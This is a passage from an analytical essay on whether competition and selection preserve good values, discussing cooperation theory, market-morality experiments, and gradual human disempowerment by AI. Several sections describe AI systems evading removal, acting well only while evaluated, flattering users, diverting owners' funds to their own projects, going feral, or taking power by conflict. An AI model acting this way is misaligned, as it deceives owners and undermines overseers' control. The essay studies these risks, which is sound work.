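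First, property rights may be imperfect, so that stronger agents seize what eudaemonic agents have saved. Blume and Easley's theorem excludes this possibility. Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might survive even large-scale theft, because minds can bargain in ways that competing plants and animals cannot. At the start of a war, rival coalitions might compete for the support of uncommitted agents. If advanced minds could prove their intentions by letting others scan them, some eudaemonic agents might secure a permanent promise of protection from the side that later won.

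Second, the original eudaemonic agents may change or produce successors who do not share their tastes. The theorem excludes this too, because it assumes that traders live forever and keep the same preferences.

Third, many people might want eudaemonic life to continue but leave the expense to others. Suppose a million people would each pay $1,000 to ensure that somebody still enjoys life in the distant future, and that a fund of $100 million would ensure it. If everyone paid $100, everyone would be better off by their own standards. But if each $100 payment raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth only a tenth of a cent to the person who makes it. So everyone spends the money on something else, and eudaemonic life dies out even though they all wanted it to last.

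The third problem, free-riding, is narrower than the other two. It does not affect a woman who wants to go on enjoying music herself, because she can buy her own concerts and nobody else can free-ride on her pleasure. It also does not affect an altruist who values every additional happy life equally, because each contribution does its full amount of good whatever others give. But it seriously threatens the vaguer and probably much more common wish that human life should continue in some worthwhile form.

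### How many agents would hold good values

Even if everyone copies the best strategy and nobody's values drift, the strategy only preserves the mixture of long-term aims people start with, so the outcome depends on what patient agents want.

Christiano is fairly hopeful. Once short-term interests have lost their influence, he expects the remaining preferences to resemble the moral views that people already profess, and he thinks the range of views would not be too broad after further reflection. If everyone then struck a bargain, he thinks the result might be 10 times worse than a future run entirely on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. Even a future worth a tenth of what it might have been would be an enormous loss, and he admits that he has mostly observed academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

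He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources. Suppose altruists, by using resources to create good lives, do 1,000 times as much good with them as others would. With 1 percent of the total, altruists would then produce about 91 percent of all the good. But the world would contain only about 1 percent of the good it could have had if altruists controlled everything, so Christiano's claim is compatible with Bostrom's fear of a great relative loss.

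Patient agents can have good or bad aims. A dictator who wants his dynasty to rule forever has reason to save for the distant future, and so does a sect that wants unbelievers punished until the end of time. Both could copy a winning strategy as readily as a humanitarian could, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect selection to remove them.

Reflection may also increase disagreement. Two people might start out agreeing that happiness matters. After much thought, one might conclude that they should fill every galaxy with as many happy minds as possible, even if these minds are all alike and never do anything, while the other concludes that happiness is worth little without friendship, achievement and variety. Each might then regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. Even when people agree, they may not act on their values, since a person can sincerely accept that she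 ought to help strangers and still spend her money on herself. And if some values are easier to persuade people of than others, as Carlsmith suspects, the views that spread most widely may not be those that best survive careful thought.

Bargaining can make up for some of this disagreement. If one group wants to preserve the Earth's forests and another wants to populate distant galaxies, both can have nearly everything they want. The two people who disagree about happiness have less to offer each other, because both want as many galaxies as they can get. They might have to split the galaxies, and each would get about half of what they hoped for.

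Shulman expects people's willingness to make small sacrifices for others to help. One of his readers complained that most people he had talked to were indifferent to suffering created as a side effect. Shulman replied that people like to create happiness when they give up little to do so, and to make up for apparent sins, as when they buy carbon offsets. A passionate minority could also use its own resources to outweigh a much larger amount of suffering that others cause for entertainment. Both Shulman and his reader were relying on impressions of people who had never controlled the resources of a galaxy.

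## Whether competition itself produces cooperation and care

Christiano starts with agents who already have good values and asks whether they could keep them. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that harsh competition produced such values in the first place. Humans, like other species, evolved under something close to the Malthusian condition, and they came to love their friends, play games and keep promises. If that kind of competition always destroyed these traits, they could not have evolved.

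Millidge's explanation is that cooperation is a very strong competitive strategy. People who work together can defeat an equal number who fight one another, so selection favoured traits that made groups work. Friends help each other through bad times, and play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to restrain. Many other mammals have similar drives, so he thinks other kinds of minds might develop them too. Ideals such as justice and duty came later and spread because societies that taught them could trade more and fight less.

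He therefore disagrees with Alexander about slack, or spare resources. Alexander thinks slack protects things that competition would destroy. Millidge thinks it mostly lets values drift at random, and random changes to something that works usually make it worse. This seems too harsh on slack. Competition may explain why people enjoy stories, but many people who had time to write long novels lived on inherited money or on somebody else's work.

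Competition may not preserve what it once produced, as Bostrom warns about play. Millidge's argument therefore depends on whether the conditions that made cooperation advantageous will last.

### Why one type need not win

Alexander's essay can suggest a final state in which every competitor has become the same ruthless maximizer. Millidge replies with the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. A great many kinds coexist, though one might expect a single super-plankton to have replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so whatever it uses for defence it cannot use for growth. Putting more into any one ability also tends to bring diminishing returns. And every species creates openings for others, at least as a source of food.

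In frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one type spreads, its rivals gain more from learning to eat, infect or avoid it, so its advantage shrinks. Types with different habits then do better, and the population settles into a mixture.

The Misers and Patrons show the difference this makes. The Misers grew about half a percentage point a year faster however rich they became, so the Patrons' share fell towards zero. Suppose instead that the Misers all buy the same kind of business and drive down its returns, while the Patrons invest elsewhere. If m is the Misers' share of the total wealth, their lead in percentage points might be:

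s = 0.5 − 0.8m

When the Misers own half of everything, they grow only a tenth of a point faster than the Patrons. When they own 62.5 percent, both groups grow at the same rate, and above that the Patrons grow faster. From any mixed starting point, the Misers' share settles at 62.5 percent and the Patrons' at 37.5 percent. The Patrons keep their music for ever, although it still costs them a tenth of their returns.

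But the Patrons' investments protect them, not their music. If a third family invested exactly as they do but spent nothing on music, it would grow about half a point faster at every share and gradually replace them. Frequency-dependent selection can preserve many ways of making a living while removing whatever each can do without. Plankton, for example, are diverse but, as Millidge says, presumably have no values.

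Competition doesn't always produce variety either. A 2026 article from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge argues that market competition can make products more alike, because firms copy one another, and can push non-monetary values out of people's decisions.

Millidge also compares frequency-dependent selection to coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against whoever is about to take over. This is more encouraging than the plankton example, because a coalition can defend members who could not defend themselves alone. Such a coalition is also the defensive alliance missing from Schmookler's list.

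### When cooperation pays

The standard model of cooperation between selfish agents is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. These are one player's earnings:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players therefore earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The fish farmers are in the same trap, but with more than two players.

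Repetition can change this. Let δ (delta) be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It resembles the discount factor in Blume and Easley's model, except that it also allows for the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

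A player who defects now earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if its total is no smaller. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is worse only for someone who cares enough about the future. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. When δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

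The threat is credible because once one player defects forever, the other can do no better than defect too. But a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Millidge prefers forgiving tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, but sometimes cooperates after a defection. Without this forgiveness, one accidental defection would leave two such players taking turns exploiting each other, each averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3.

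Milder punishment requires more patience. Against strict tit-for-tat, a player can defect every other round and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least two-thirds. Millidge's claim that forgiving tit-for-tat is the optimal strategy is too strong. For example, nothing does better than defecting against an opponent who always defects.

These thresholds show that cooperation can last, but not that it will begin. If everyone defects, nobody gains by being the first to change. But suppose people meet at random and give the next round a weight of 0.9. Two players who cooperate until somebody cheats earn 30 each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the cooperator earns 9 and the defector 14. If higher earnings mean faster growth, the cooperators spread once they make up more than one-seventeenth of the population, or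 about 6 percent. Below that they die out. Cooperators do better as they become more common, which is the opposite of what happens with the plankton.

So a small village of cooperators could start a cooperative world, which supports Millidge's view. Patience also makes cooperation easier to sustain, so if Christiano is right that selection favours the patient, it should favour cooperation too. But the same reasoning applies to cooperation that most people would want to prevent. For example, sellers who meet every week can keep prices high by threatening one another with a price war, and soldiers who trust one another are better at conquering their neighbours.

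### The conditions, and which of them machines might break

Millidge doesn't claim that cooperation evolves everywhere. He names several conditions, and asks whether they would hold in a world with trillions of competing AI systems:

| Condition | Why it matters | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable power | The others can unite against a bully | One system might get far ahead |
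| Gains from trade | Both sides can profit from a deal | Systems with one goal each might have little to trade |
| Cheating that others can punish | Much of morality deals with cheats | Systems that read one another's minds might end cheating |
| Memory and repeated dealings | People can reward past conduct | Longer memories would help cooperation |
| Communication | Agreements require it | Systems could exchange thoughts directly |
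| Limited foresight | Rules are cheaper than working out every case | Systems might calculate exactly when to cheat |

He distinguishes between being stronger than any single rival and being stronger than all rivals combined. A system three times as strong as each of its ten rivals can beat any one of them, but not four of them together. However, the rivals have to unite in time, and a system that can copy itself may soon be more than three times as strong as each of them.

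The condition about trade may also not hold for machines. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to exchange. But if one machine wants only paperclips and another wants only staplers, both want all the metal, and a longer life gives them more time to fight over it. Machines might also avoid the game by merging into one agent.

The last condition bears most directly on human values. Millidge thinks rules such as "do not steal" summarise the lessons of many repeated games. Most thieves come to regret stealing, and nobody has time to work out which thefts would be safe. Suppose a shopkeeper owes money to a supplier who has no way to collect and, being about to retire, can no longer threaten to stop dealing with him. An honest shopkeeper pays anyway, out of habit or principle, while one who calculated every case would not. Much of what people admire in one another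 is keeping such rules even when calculation favours breaking them. A mind that could always calculate might still cooperate, perhaps in every case, but Millidge says it would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense.

On the whole he thinks machines might cooperate better than people do, because they could remember every betrayal and inspect one another's thoughts. He notes that if cheating became impossible, many human values would lose their purpose, though he allows that this might be good.

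### Mice, markets and morals

Economists can run short experiments to test whether people behave worse in a market. In the best-known one, *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Bonn a choice between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, the mice were young and healthy but lacked the genetic traits the laboratory wanted. Without the experiment, the laboratory would have killed them all. The experimenters bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

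In Falk and Szech's experiment, 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone let a mouse die for 10 euros. Other people bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros, knowing that the mouse would die if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers in these pairs, 26 (72 percent) were willing to take 10 euros or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers according to the environmental law blog Legal Planet (2013), the figure was 76 percent, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. When people traded things of no moral importance, the setting made little difference. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

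Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results could just as well show the opposite. Shoppers normally accept or reject a fixed price, as the people who decided alone did, and seldom haggle over how to divide a known sum. Breyer and Weimann also pointed out that similar proportions of mice died in both settings, 45.9 percent when people decided alone and 47.7 percent when they bargained in pairs.

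Falk and Szech answered the second point by arguing that either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing, so only about 21 percent of the mice (0.459 × 0.459) should have died if morals had stayed the same. Breyer and Weimann replied that this figure is too low, because somebody who would accept 5 euros can make a deal with somebody who insists on 15. Their arithmetic is right, and the correct figure depends on how many people would have accepted much less than 10 euros and how many would have refused any sum.

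Their most damaging criticism was that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. The people who decided alone did so once, for example, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some bargained over the money in pairs and others decided without a market, and some of each did so once and others ten times. These are the proportions willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less:

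| | Without a market | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

The number of rounds had a large effect, and the market had almost none. One reason is that both studies classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave them ten chances to lapse. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 percent, with or without a market. The researchers suggest that some people treated one good deed as permission for a later bad one. Average behaviour stayed stable over the ten rounds.

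The falling price of a mouse's life also has a simpler explanation. There were nine sellers and only seven buyers, so one would expect a low price for almost anything. The economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors varied the numbers of buyers and sellers and found that prices depended mainly on those numbers, not on whether the trade harmed anyone.

Some markets do seem to make people behave worse, however. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports an experiment in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one version each person could trade one unit, and in another three. In a third version any single trader could supply or buy everything on offer, so a person who refused to trade could expect somebody else to do it instead. In the first version, 16 percent of people tried to make trades that brought them almost nothing and did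 comparatively great harm. The figure rose to 32 percent in the second version and 83 percent in the third. Trade in the third version was about what one would expect if people did not care about the vaccines at all.

Yet the traders considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets. In the third, they mostly stopped acting on that view. Groups made up only of people with middling scruples behaved just as badly, so a few unscrupulous traders did not cause this. Repetition cannot explain the difference between decisions inside and outside the market, because both were repeated equally often. Ziegler and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the thought that if I don't do it, somebody else will.

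This counts against Millidge's argument, since the excuse is strongest where each competitor is easy to replace. An upload whose employer could start a willing copy within a second would have the excuse in every job. However, people who still disapprove of what they are doing may vote for a law against it.

### Forty-five ways to ask one question

Many experiments have pointed in different directions, which may partly reflect differences in their design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked independent research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs simultaneously and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 to each.

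The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival, which tempted them to lie. In another, the fastest worker in a group of 25 won £10, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third awarded symbolic medals for a task and then let people raise or lower one another's pay.

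On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If individual behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. When Huber and colleagues analysed all 45 designs in the same way, seven showed at least some evidence of harm, two showed some evidence of improvement, and 36 showed no clear effect. The results varied much more than chance would explain. The researchers estimate that a single design could easily show anything from a moderate harm to a modest benefit, so no single experiment, including the one with the mice, can support a general claim about competition and morals.

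One team also reported in The Conversation (2023) that the losers in its number-guessing game became more dishonest, by about a third of a standard deviation, while the winners did not change. The analysis was exploratory and nobody had repeated it. If the result holds up, it would fit the idea that people keep their scruples while they have some slack and drop them when they are falling behind.

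A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that they show how given people respond when their incentives change, whereas selection changes the makeup of the population. No participant went bankrupt, multiplied, or was permanently replaced by someone less scrupulous. The competitors in the 45 designs were also strangers on the internet, without the lasting relationships that make cooperation worthwhile. A small effect in a short experiment could become large over centuries if dishonest firms grew faster and their successors stayed dishonest, while a large effect might not outlast the experiment. To study selection, researchers would have to follow firms or communities long enough to see some of them disappear, and check whether the survivors passed on their conduct.

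### Fairness in fifteen societies

Comparisons of societies whose customs formed over generations address the question more directly. Joseph Henrich and thirteen colleagues studied 2,148 people from fifteen populations in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). The populations included the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who bought none of their food, and townspeople in Missouri who bought all of it. The researchers measured each community's dependence on markets by the share of calories that households bought.

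In the simplest of three games, one person divided a day's local wage with an anonymous stranger, who had no say. In the second, the stranger could refuse the offer, which left both with nothing. In the third, an onlooker could give up some of her own money to punish a low offer. People from communities that depended more on markets made fairer offers in all three. When the share of food that people bought was 20 percentage points higher, offers were higher by about 2 to 3.4 percent of the money. If the relationship is linear, offers from people who buy all their food would exceed offers from people who buy none by 10 to 17 percent of the money. The comparison controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, and the size of the household and community.

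Henrich's explanation for this supports Millidge. Kinship and friendship can sustain cooperation in a small band, but not among thousands of strangers. Societies with rules for fair dealing between strangers could trade more, so they prospered, and their rules spread through conquest, imitation and leaders' choices. Larger communities were also more willing to punish unfairness, as one would expect where people don't all know each other's reputations. Members of world religions made higher offers in some of the games.

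But a comparison made at one time cannot show whether trade or fairness came first. Traders may prefer to visit places where people are already fair. The games also used cash and anonymous partners, conditions that resemble shopping and are rare in some communities. A forager who offers little to a stranger may still be very generous, sharing meat with everyone in camp. Dividing a day's wage fairly is also very different from looking after somebody who will never be able to repay.

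### Cooperation without care

Readers who commented on Millidge's talk mostly accepted that competition can produce cooperation, but questioned whether cooperation is what people want to preserve. One doubted that trust and affection among machines would include humans. Another pointed out that humans cooperate very well with one another, but that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

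This should worry people because cooperation in the repeated game depends on each player being able to retaliate. If the weaker player can only cooperate, the stronger one gets 5 in every round by exploiting it and only 3 by being fair, no matter how patient the stronger player is. One reader thought people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them would leave them open to exploitation by selfish agents that copy themselves quickly, and he expected humans to be dead before the interesting cooperation began.

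People look after those who cannot repay them, and Millidge's theory can partly explain why. Anyone may fall ill, so a custom of nursing the sick is a kind of insurance. Tenderness towards helpless strangers may also grow out of what parents feel for infants, who would die without it. Neither explanation applies easily to software minds, which can restore a backup when something goes wrong and have no infancy, since each copy starts out fully developed.

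Millidge suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they would have reason to unite against one whose only goal was to make paperclips. He also hopes that direct connections between brains and computers will let people take part in the machines' society. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on someone building in the right values at the start rather than on competition to produce them.

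Even a cooperative society might contain nobody who benefits from it. The reader who doubted that humans would be included gave the example of corporations. They have reputations and make agreements, which is useful, but he does not care about a corporation for its own sake, and he thought a world containing only corporations would be dead. Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't require feeling, since a program a few lines long can play tit-for-tat. If Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers were unconscious, they could be perfectly honest with one another and there would still be nobody to benefit.

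Another objection came from a reader who distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly for some other purpose. In the second case, he thought it made little difference whether the friendliness was a habit or a fresh calculation each time, because people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. A child who always asked his parents for lifts, for example, stops asking when he grows up. An ally that was friendly only out of habit would betray its friends slightly later than one that calculated. He therefore thought Millidge was wrong to treat limited foresight as a protection for values, since even people of very modest intelligence constantly revise their habits.

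That objection is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why evolution gave people real affection when strategic friendliness might have been enough. Part of the reason may be that our ancestors could not calculate well enough to rely on strategy. People may also look for signs of real attachment and reward it because friends are more valuable if they stay even when the friendship no longer benefits them. Machines that could inspect one another might reward attachment even more reliably. However, a machine could also win its partners' trust without liking them, by making an unbreakable commitment to keep its agreements.

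Even if competition favours something like affection, it might not be affection as people know it. One reader imagined tool-using social animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs do the same job, and similarly such an animal might seek out certain companions as friends do, but only because it associates them with food. How much of friendship such an animal would have depends on which parts of human friendship one considers essential.

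Another reader argued that no natural force, whether slack or competition, systematically produces goodness. A commenter who appears to be Millidge mostly agreed, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and accepting that future cooperation need not include humans or resemble our current values. The human example is enough to refute the claim that harsh competition is always incompatible with love and play. But evolution had to work with animals that raised helpless young, could not read one another's minds and could not redesign themselves, and competing software minds might share none of these limitations.

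## What happens when institutions no longer need people

In a repeated game, a stronger player has a selfish reason to be fair only if the weaker one can retaliate. Ordinary people can retaliate against firms and governments by withholding work, taxes or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they depended on people. If AI systems can supply what people supply now, that dependence ends, and competition may push these institutions away from what people want.

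This could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked and every firm, ministry and household had a good reason for using it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the deliberate ways people control institutions, such as voting, striking and choosing between products, from the influence people have without trying, because institutions need them. A government that lets its farmers starve, for example, soon has no harvest to tax. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is larger, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society run without it.

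Allan Dafoe calls the gradual loss of values to competition "value erosion". In gradual disempowerment, what competitors give up is human involvement itself.

### Wages and the economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. People buy coffee with their wages, which gives firms a reason to produce it and pay workers. Earlier machines did not stop this because workers who lost one task moved to another. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. If AI can do nearly all tasks, workers have nowhere to move to and most consumers no longer receive wages.

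Competition makes it expensive to keep people in their jobs. Suppose a freight broker has an employee approve every contract, which takes ten minutes. A rival lets an AI system accept offers within a second and gets the best ones. The broker must drop the approvals or lose customers. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for staff that don't apply to programs. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students stop learning to translate because they expect software to do it, the shortage of translators gives firms another reason to buy the software.

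Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguished two senses of being outcompeted. Suppose people receive all income at first, and their income then grows by 2 percent a year, from dividends and state payments, while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 50 years their income is 2.7 times as high, but it makes up only 2.3 percent of the total. People are richer but now direct very little economic activity.

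The loss becomes absolute if people and machines need the same scarce things. If the price of land rises in step with the economy, the same people can afford less than a fortieth as much land as before. A woman who owns her farm is safe, but a tenant might go hungry even during a record economic boom. Suppliers might also stop making things that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a world in which entertainment is almost free but some necessities are impossible to get.

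### Beliefs that no longer need believers

Beliefs and customs can spread even when they harm the people who hold them, but there has been a limit to the harm. A community with a very harmful creed tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the creed disappeared with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. AI systems could remove this limit, because they could write a creed's songs, argue for it online and pass it on to later systems even if no living person followed it.

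In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about it, so later models learned from text about Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave the same way. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading, but Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

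AI companions have unlimited patience, which few friends can match, and as more of cultural life passes through AI systems, people who avoid them miss more of it. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the present state of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence on the countries around them.

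In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) says he thinks the point about ruinous creeds is great. But he expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because producers will make what customers want. He also expects people to see that those exploited by machines do badly, and to copy those who are flourishing. One of the paper's authors replied that culture largely determines what customers want, so whoever produces most of it can shape the demand for it.

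Another reader of Davidson's notes drew a more hopeful lesson from the court of Louis XVI. The courtiers read Voltaire, who was hostile to their privileges, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if only 1 percent of AI writers took the side of humans, they might be as entertaining as the other 99 percent, and people could choose the message they preferred. The human side would then not lose readers for being duller, though people could still be won over by flattery.

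### Taxpayers, soldiers and clerks

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Those that faced strong rivals needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will obey him, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need much less from its citizens. It might also detect protests before they began. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted and carried out the laws, and explained them to the politicians who voted on them. Governments that resisted these changes would have to worry about neighbours that adopted them, because keeping people in the chain of command may make a country slower to react. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, which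 argues that seemingly beneficial inventions can make people worse off by helping less equal kinds of state compete.

The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. But relying on such income does not always leave citizens poor or powerless. Some Gulf monarchies give generous benefits to citizens who have little political power, and Norway, which was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, has remained one.

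Norway's example suggests that it matters which institutions a country has before the money arrives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues that governments should pass a tax on AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens' needs.

### Why one domain might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could correct an economy that stopped serving people by demanding redistribution, or that a free press could check oppressive governments by exposing them. Influence between institutions can do harm as well as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and smokers. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and they would have more money to fight it as they replaced more workers.

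A remedy in one domain may also weaken people in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government now has power over its citizens that it lacked when their work funded it. People who live on the payment instead of working can't oppose a policy by going on strike. The arrangement solves the economic problem only if the government remains trustworthy even as it needs its citizens less.

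Davidson asked why the three domains, which start out in fairly good order, should not keep one another that way. This is a fair question, because mutual reinforcement strengthens whichever tendency is already there. He read the paper as starting with a loss of economic power, which then weakens people's hold on culture and the state. If people kept their wealth, the decline might never begin. One of the paper's authors answered that it could still begin if people came to believe that they should hand over power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage such beliefs even if nobody had yet lost any income.

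### Wild machines or domesticated ones

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence to AI systems even if those systems behave well. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the systems will not keep behaving well, because selection will act on them as well as on the firms that use them. He argues that they will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary, since firms and armies will adapt them to different purposes. New systems will resemble old ones, since developers reuse designs and data. Some will spread faster than others, since users will copy the ones that work best.

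Traits other than usefulness can also help an AI system spread. Suppose a hospital has two systems. It could remove the first in an afternoon, but payroll and patient records depend so heavily on the second that removing it would stop operations for a month. Ten years later, the second is more likely to still be in use. Similarly, a company's system that must never break the law has fewer options than a rival's that only has to avoid getting caught. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions.

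He thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but its reasoning was much harder to inspect. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not foreseen. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that their systems became more selfish.

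The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions hold for domestic dogs as well as for wolves. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, but for thousands of years people have killed dogs that bit them or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far, developers decide which AI systems have successors, as they did when GPT-5 followed GPT-4.

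Boudry and Friederich also argue that fierce competition between companies need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and accidents ruin reputations. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the company.

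They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand it so poorly. They also do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will order lethal machines. And they agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, or "go feral", selection could produce selfish and dangerous ones.

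Boudry and Friederich's weakest reply is to the worry that a clever system might behave well only while people are deciding whether to keep it. They object that a system would have to be selfish already to want to deceive anyone. But deception doesn't require selfishness. If users keep the systems that tell them what they like to hear, flattery will spread even if no system has any intentions. Their stronger argument is that a gradual evolution of selfishness would have to continue for many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

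The dispute continues. In a recent paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, three biologists and AI researchers warned of "evolvable AI" and argued against Boudry and Friederich. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal has since published his response and a short reply from the three.

Domestication is a good answer to Hendrycks but not to Kulveit and colleagues, because domesticated machines serve their breeders, which in this case are companies and governments under competitive pressure of their own. An AI system's perfect obedience to its owner does not protect people the owner no longer needs. Aircraft, for example, became safer partly because passengers had money to spend and did not want to die. If passengers had had no money, airlines would have had less reason to care what they wanted.

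### Owners with obedient machines

Davidson's main objection is that people could lose their wages and still have income, because they own land, companies and computers. If AI systems own nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, the Malthusian condition might leave them little to save, and governments could tax that.

On this view, competition would not force the owners to give up their property either. An owner who insists on approving every decision will fall behind, as the freight broker did, but he could keep his property and collect the profits by letting his AI system invest his money without supervision.

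Many people own very little, so Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands, a danger he takes seriously. But he guesses that a world where everyone loses power, even though engineers have learned to make AI do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

History gives some reason to doubt that ownership is enough. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats had all the land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Davidson replies that future owners will have AI systems to invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for clients today. A commenter objected that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in companies such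 as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with good advice. Another answered that the same laws would exclude most AI systems. The restrictions would therefore favour a few well-connected people over everyone else, but they would not favour AI systems over people.

Living on property is also riskier than living on wages. A worker who loses her savings to a thief can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lives on investments, they all depend on the state to protect those investments.

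Even people at the head of an institution may not control it. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. One of the paper's authors expects government AI systems to serve the institution in the same way, while the officials nominally in charge approve whatever the systems propose. A reader pointed out that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered this. If the comparison holds, AI systems would take power through open conflict, and the account of a gradual shift would be misleading.

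The owners' position is weakest if their AI systems are mostly but not completely obedient. Suppose two neighbours each have $1 million. One uses a fully trustworthy system that earns 8 percent a year. The other uses a more capable system that earns 12 percent but diverts 2 percentage points to its own projects, which also grow by 12 percent a year. After 50 years, the first neighbour has $47 million, the second has $117 million, and the second system's projects are worth $172 million. If everyone chooses the more capable system, AI systems end up with more than half of all wealth, even though every owner is richer than they would have been with the trustworthy one.

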